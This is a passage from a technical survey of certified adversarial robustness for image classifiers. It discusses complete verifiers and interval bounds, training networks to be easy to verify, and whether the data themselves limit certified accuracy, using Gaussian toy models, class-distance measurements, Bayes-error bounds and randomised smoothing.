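| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |
| All tools together | 27 | 12 | 21 |

The share is low partly by design, because 18 of the 60 instances (30%) were chosen from the original timeouts, which made up only 5% of all the test images. Since 21 instances remained open, α,β-CROWN had already solved at least three of them with more time or different hardware. Vibecheck found a counterexample for one instance in about four seconds, while every other tool failed on it. Some timeouts may therefore be due to a weak attack rather than a difficult proof.

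### What a complete verifier adds to interval bounds

The gain from replacing IBP with a complete verifier depends on how the network was trained. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the gain was 19 percentage points for the small adversarially trained network and zero for the same architecture with certified training. On the large network with certified training, the complete verifiers did worse than IBP because they could prove nothing within the time limit.

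*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that when a network is trained directly on a verifier's bounds, a stronger verifier adds little. Methods that leave the interval bounds looser depend on branch and bound after training. The paper's own method, IBP-R, is an extreme case. On its four-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP's intervals are about 30 times too wide, so intervals alone could probably prove very little of the network's certified accuracy.

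IBP-R prepares the network for branch and bound in two ways. It trains against attacks in a much larger box than the one used in testing, so that the margins in the smaller box are wide. It also penalises the gap between the relaxation and the true network, so that the verifier needs fewer splits.

### Training networks to be easy to verify

Another approach directly reduces the number of undecided ReLUs. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks to have sparse weights and stable ReLUs. Sparsity alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and greater ReLU stability then made verification 4 to 13 times faster. This gain is modest compared with the worst-case count, in which stabilising four ReLUs would give a factor of 16. Stability also limits what the network can represent,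 because a network whose ReLUs are all stable on a box is linear there and can't bend its decision boundary within the box.

Researchers in control engineering have gone further and put branch and bound inside the training loop. Their networks must satisfy a condition over a whole region of states, for example that a controller always brings a drone back to a stable position. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), the loop works as follows:

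1. Train the network on sample points for a fixed number of epochs.
2. Divide the region into boxes and bound the network's output on each.
3. Split every box that fails the condition, down to a minimum size.
4. Add the centres of the boxes that still fail to the training data, and repeat.

If the verifier eventually accepts the network, the condition holds everywhere in the region. The paper does not guarantee that it will, so the loop lacks the limit on corrections that the learning theorems for perfect verifiers require.

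*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) trains on the verifier's bounds instead of on single points. It minimises the certified violation on each box of inputs and splits the boxes where the bound stays too loose. A 2026 competition benchmark includes a controller for a simulated quadrotor that was trained with this method. The network has 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 instances, with an average time limit of under 30 seconds, while no other tool solved more than nine.

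Splitting a region into boxes works with six inputs but not with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, where halving every side once would create about 10⁹²⁵ boxes. A training loop for images could split ReLUs instead, but it would have to verify a separate box for each of 50,000 images. At one second per image, an epoch would take 14 hours and a typical run of 260 epochs about five months.

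## Does the data itself keep certified accuracy below benign accuracy?

Nobody has shown that the data keep certified accuracy far below benign accuracy when perturbations are small. There must be some limit as the radius grows, because a large enough change can turn one class into another. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one study estimates the limit at near 90%. That is far above the 35% certified with interval training, but the estimate relies on a long extrapolation and three human raters.

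### Two overlapping classes

Suppose an input is a single number from one of two equally common classes. It follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class. The best classifier predicts the sign of the input, and its benign accuracy is Φ(μ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

An adversary with radius ε below μ can move every positive input down by ε and every negative input up by ε. This shifts the class means to μ − ε and −(μ − ε), so no classifier can exceed Φ(μ − ε) accuracy against this adversary. The sign classifier achieves this accuracy.

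| μ | ε | Best benign accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 99.87% | 99.38% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1 | 99.87% | 97.72% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 99.87% | 84.1% | 15.7 |

IBP is exact on a network that outputs its input, so certified accuracy here equals the best robust accuracy. A better verifier, more data or a larger network cannot close the gap between certified and benign accuracy. The size of this gap depends on how far apart the classes are relative to ε.

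The same classifier has both the highest benign accuracy and the highest robust accuracy, so this gap is not a trade-off. There would be a trade-off only if different classifiers achieved the two maxima, so that gaining robustness meant losing benign accuracy.

### Features that an adversary can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution with a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability p and the opposite label otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1.

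A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but averaging all d of them reduces the noise to 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. With that many weak features, η is only 0.054, so an adversary can reverse the average's sign by changing every feature slightly. The table uses p = 95%.

| Radius ε | Accuracy using the weak features | Accuracy using the strong feature |
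|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| η/2 | 93.3% | 95% |
| η | 50% | 95% |
| 2η | 0.13% | 95% |

The strong feature withstands every radius below 1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for ε of at least 2η, any classifier with a benign error of δ satisfies

> robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 95% the factor is 19, so a benign accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. This is because the adversary can give a positive input the weak features of a negative one. A positive input whose strong feature is +1 then looks exactly like an unperturbed negative input whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels these unperturbed inputs correctly must therefore mislabel the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common.

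The theorem applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly, so more data cannot help. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, enough data made the classifier robust.

Some experiments fit this account. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise benign accuracy with few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it on the full datasets. When they gave a linear MNIST classifier more of the weakly informative pixels, its benign accuracy rose and its robustness fell. These results show that classifiers use fragile features, but don't show that photographs lack robust features that would give equally high accuracy.

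According to *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), the trade-off in its models comes entirely from non-robust features and disappears without them. In the distribution above, removing the weak features also removes the trade-off, but only because it lowers the attainable benign accuracy to 95%.

The trade-off in TRADES, the training method mentioned earlier, has a different basis. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits robust error into two parts:

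> robust error = benign error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but not robustly. For the sign classifier with μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the benign error is 15.9% and the boundary error is 15.0%, which add up to a robust error of 30.9%. TRADES minimises a loss with one term for each of these two errors and a weight that sets the balance between them.

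This equation holds for every classifier on every distribution, so it does not imply that reducing one part must increase the other. The paper also proves that its upper bounds on the two parts are the tightest that hold for all distributions and classifiers, but this tightness concerns the worst distribution, which may be very different from photographs.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off is not inherent in image data. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

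| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, these distances leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

The boxes around two images do not overlap if the images are more than 2ε apart, and all these distances are larger than that. Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes of a whole distribution are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. An input moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

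The theorem needs a gap between all images that could occur, but the measurements cover only finite samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution. They add that close pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets, and conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic.

A sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 3,072 weak features each, the probability that even one pair of examples from different classes differs by 3 or less in every feature is below 10⁻³⁰. The theorem applies from a radius of ε = 0.11. At that radius, the smallest distance between classes is almost certainly more than 27 times ε, compared with about 7 times on CIFAR-10. Yet a classifier with 99% benign accuracy on this distribution can have at most 19% robust accuracy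 at that radius.

Yang and colleagues object that this distribution is not separated, because normal noise can take any value, and argue that separation is realistic for images. But in thousands of dimensions, we can't tell from distances within a sample whether the distribution is separated or overlapping. Their measurements do show that a classifier can be accurate and robust at 8/255 on all the CIFAR-10 training images, by storing them. They also show that above a radius of 0.106, or 27/255, the boxes around at least one pair of training images from different classes overlap, so no classifier can be accurate and robust on both.

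Even if a perfectly robust classifier exists, there may not be enough data to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a construction in which the sign of one coordinate reveals the label, but an adversary can flip it. The other coordinates place the input at a corner of a hypercube, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each corner. Ordinary learning is easy because the first coordinate is enough. A robust learner has to use the other coordinates, and because the rule is arbitrary, it can only memorise the label of each corner. With 20 such coordinates there are about a million corners, so 50,000 examples cover at most 5% of them, and the learner has to guess on the rest.

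Better evidence against a fixed trade-off comes from training changes that raise both accuracies. When Yang and colleagues added dropout to TRADES on SVHN, benign accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. The network trained without dropout therefore cannot have been at a limit set by the data. Carmon and colleagues also raised both accuracies on CIFAR-10 by adding training images. These results don't show how much further both accuracies can rise.

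### A limit calculated from Bayes error

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to calculate the limit for particular datasets. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier can have on unperturbed inputs, and it is above zero where classes overlap. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the probability density of each class. For images they use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump around every training image and averages the bumps.
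2. Spread each density over the box of allowed perturbations, as if a random perturbation had moved every input.
3. Find the best decision boundary for the spread densities. Count as lost every input within ε of this boundary and every other input on the wrong side of it.

On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the calculated limit on certified accuracy at ε = 0.15 is 85.7%, and the trained network reaches 84.2%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the limit is 67.49%, and the best published result cited is 62.84%. The calculated limit falls as ε grows on every dataset tested.

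However, the formula does not give a valid upper bound. For the two normal distributions with μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, it gives a limit of 68.4%, but the sign classifier reaches 69.1%. This happens because the formula moves each input twice, first at random in step 2 and then towards the boundary in step 3, while a real adversary moves it only once. The discrepancy is small here, but it may not be for photographs.

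The density estimate is another weakness, because with 3,072 coordinates the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps. Given the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, box-shaped bumps extending less than 0.106 in each direction would not overlap between classes, so the estimated Bayes error of CIFAR-10 would be zero. Wider bumps make the classes overlap, which lowers the calculated limit.

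Published results also cast doubt on the supposed limit of 67.49%. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model to estimate how likely a noisy image is under each class, and certified the resulting classifier by randomised smoothing. They report 70.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Changing every colour value by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.43, so these certificates cover the whole ℓ∞ box. Their result exceeds the limit by 3.2 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, ruling out sampling error as the explanation takes about 1,800 test images.

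Attack results also suggest that Zhang and Sun's limit is too low. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison withstands AutoAttack on 75.3% of images at 8/255, four times the radius used to calculate the limit. If the limit were correct, AutoAttack would have to be missing adversarial examples for at least 7.8% of all test images.

Zhang and Sun also calculate limits under a stricter definition that requires a correct prediction for every real example in the box, including examples with other labels. If classes overlap everywhere, as two normal distributions do, no input can meet this requirement. On Moons, their network's score falls from 84.24% to less than 10⁻⁷. These stricter limits do not apply to certified accuracy as researchers normally measure it.

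The limit on accuracy is higher for probabilistic robustness, a weaker requirement that allows the prediction to change for a small share of the perturbations in the box. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that the error is then at least the Bayes error for full robustness within a much smaller box.

### Perturbed images that no longer show their label

Robust accuracy counts a prediction as wrong if it differs from the original label, even if the perturbation has changed what the image shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined whether perturbations at 8/255 change what CIFAR-10 images show.

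They first measured how robustness improves with scale. They adversarially trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For perfect image quality, their main formula for the loss is

> loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the experiments determine the other constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. Converted to accuracy under attack, E corresponds to a ceiling of about 90%.

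Their best network, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% without an attack. They estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The ceiling is therefore an extrapolation over almost nine orders of magnitude of compute, and it describes one family of networks and one training method. A different architecture could have a smaller E, so the formula alone does not establish a limit for every classifier.

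They then had three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one human did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, because the image now appeared to show a different class. In the rest, the raters could not see any clear object.

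On average, the humans gave the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 images. If they classified all of the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling formula. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the humans' estimated accuracy to 96.46%.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The raters also misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 images in their unperturbed form, so the attack did not cause all their errors. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the attack targeted the network, not the raters, so the figure does not measure how well people would classify images designed to fool them. Such images might cause more errors.

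A classifier can also be robust on images that mislead people. Suppose a perturbed cat looks like a dog to every rater. A classifier could still label everything in the box around the original image as a cat. It would lose accuracy only if that box contained real photographs of dogs or overlapped with the boxes around them. The invalid images therefore show that the benchmark sometimes requires a label that people would reject, but they don't show that error is unavoidable.

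This also explains how such images can exist at 8/255 even though Yang and colleagues found no two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes closer than 54/255. Two ordinary photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one colour value, so their ℓ∞ distance is large. An attack can make small, coordinated changes to thousands of values, which can alter what people see without bringing the image close to any other photograph in the dataset.

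Bartoldson and colleagues tested only a radius of 8/255. A smaller radius allows only a subset of those perturbations, so it should produce fewer invalid images, but they did not measure how quickly the number falls as the radius shrinks.

### Noise and dimension in randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing has a limitation for ℓ∞ perturbations that comes from the method and gets worse as the number of pixels grows. Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 ball, which needs a radius of ε√d to cover an ℓ∞ box of radius ε in d dimensions.

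| Images | Colour values d | ℓ2 radius needed for 2/255 | ℓ2 radius needed for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 3.04 | 12.2 |

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trained the underlying network against attacks on its smoothed version. On CIFAR-10 they certified up to 63% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but only about 25% at 1.75. On ImageNet they certified 17% at 3.5, the largest radius in their main results. An ℓ2 ball of that size covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 2.3/255.

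Increasing the noise raises the certified radius but makes the images harder to classify. Even if the network recognises the correct class in 99.9% of the noisy copies and another class in the remaining 0.1%, the radius is only 3.09 times the noise's standard deviation. A radius of 12.2 on ImageNet would then require a standard deviation of about 3.9, while the full range from black to white is 1.

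Other kinds of noise do not avoid this growth. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, studied noise distributions that guarantee ℓp robustness for every underlying classifier, with p above 2. They proved that, for 99% of pixels,

> average squared noise ≥ constant × d^(1−2/p) · ε² · (1 − δ)/δ²,

where δ is the difference between the scores of the top two classes. For ℓ∞ the exponent of d becomes 1, so the standard deviation has to grow in proportion to ε√d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. Such noise depends on dimension in essentially the same way as Gaussian noise.

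These theorems constrain the noise, and accuracy suffers only if the noise hides the class. Suppose every pixel value is 0.3 in one class and 0.7 in the other, and the classifier compares the average brightness with 0.5. If each image has 150,528 values and the noise has a standard deviation of 25, the classifier labels 99.9% of noisy copies correctly, because averaging cancels most of the noise. Blum and colleagues expect the noise to overwhelm the useful information in real images, where averaging preserves less of that information.

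For any number of pixels, the brightness classifier is robust at every ℓ∞ radius below 0.2, and IBP proves this without adding noise. The noise theorems therefore don't limit deterministic certificates. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Altstidl and colleagues certify far more images deterministically than the roughly 25% that Salman and colleagues certified with smoothing.
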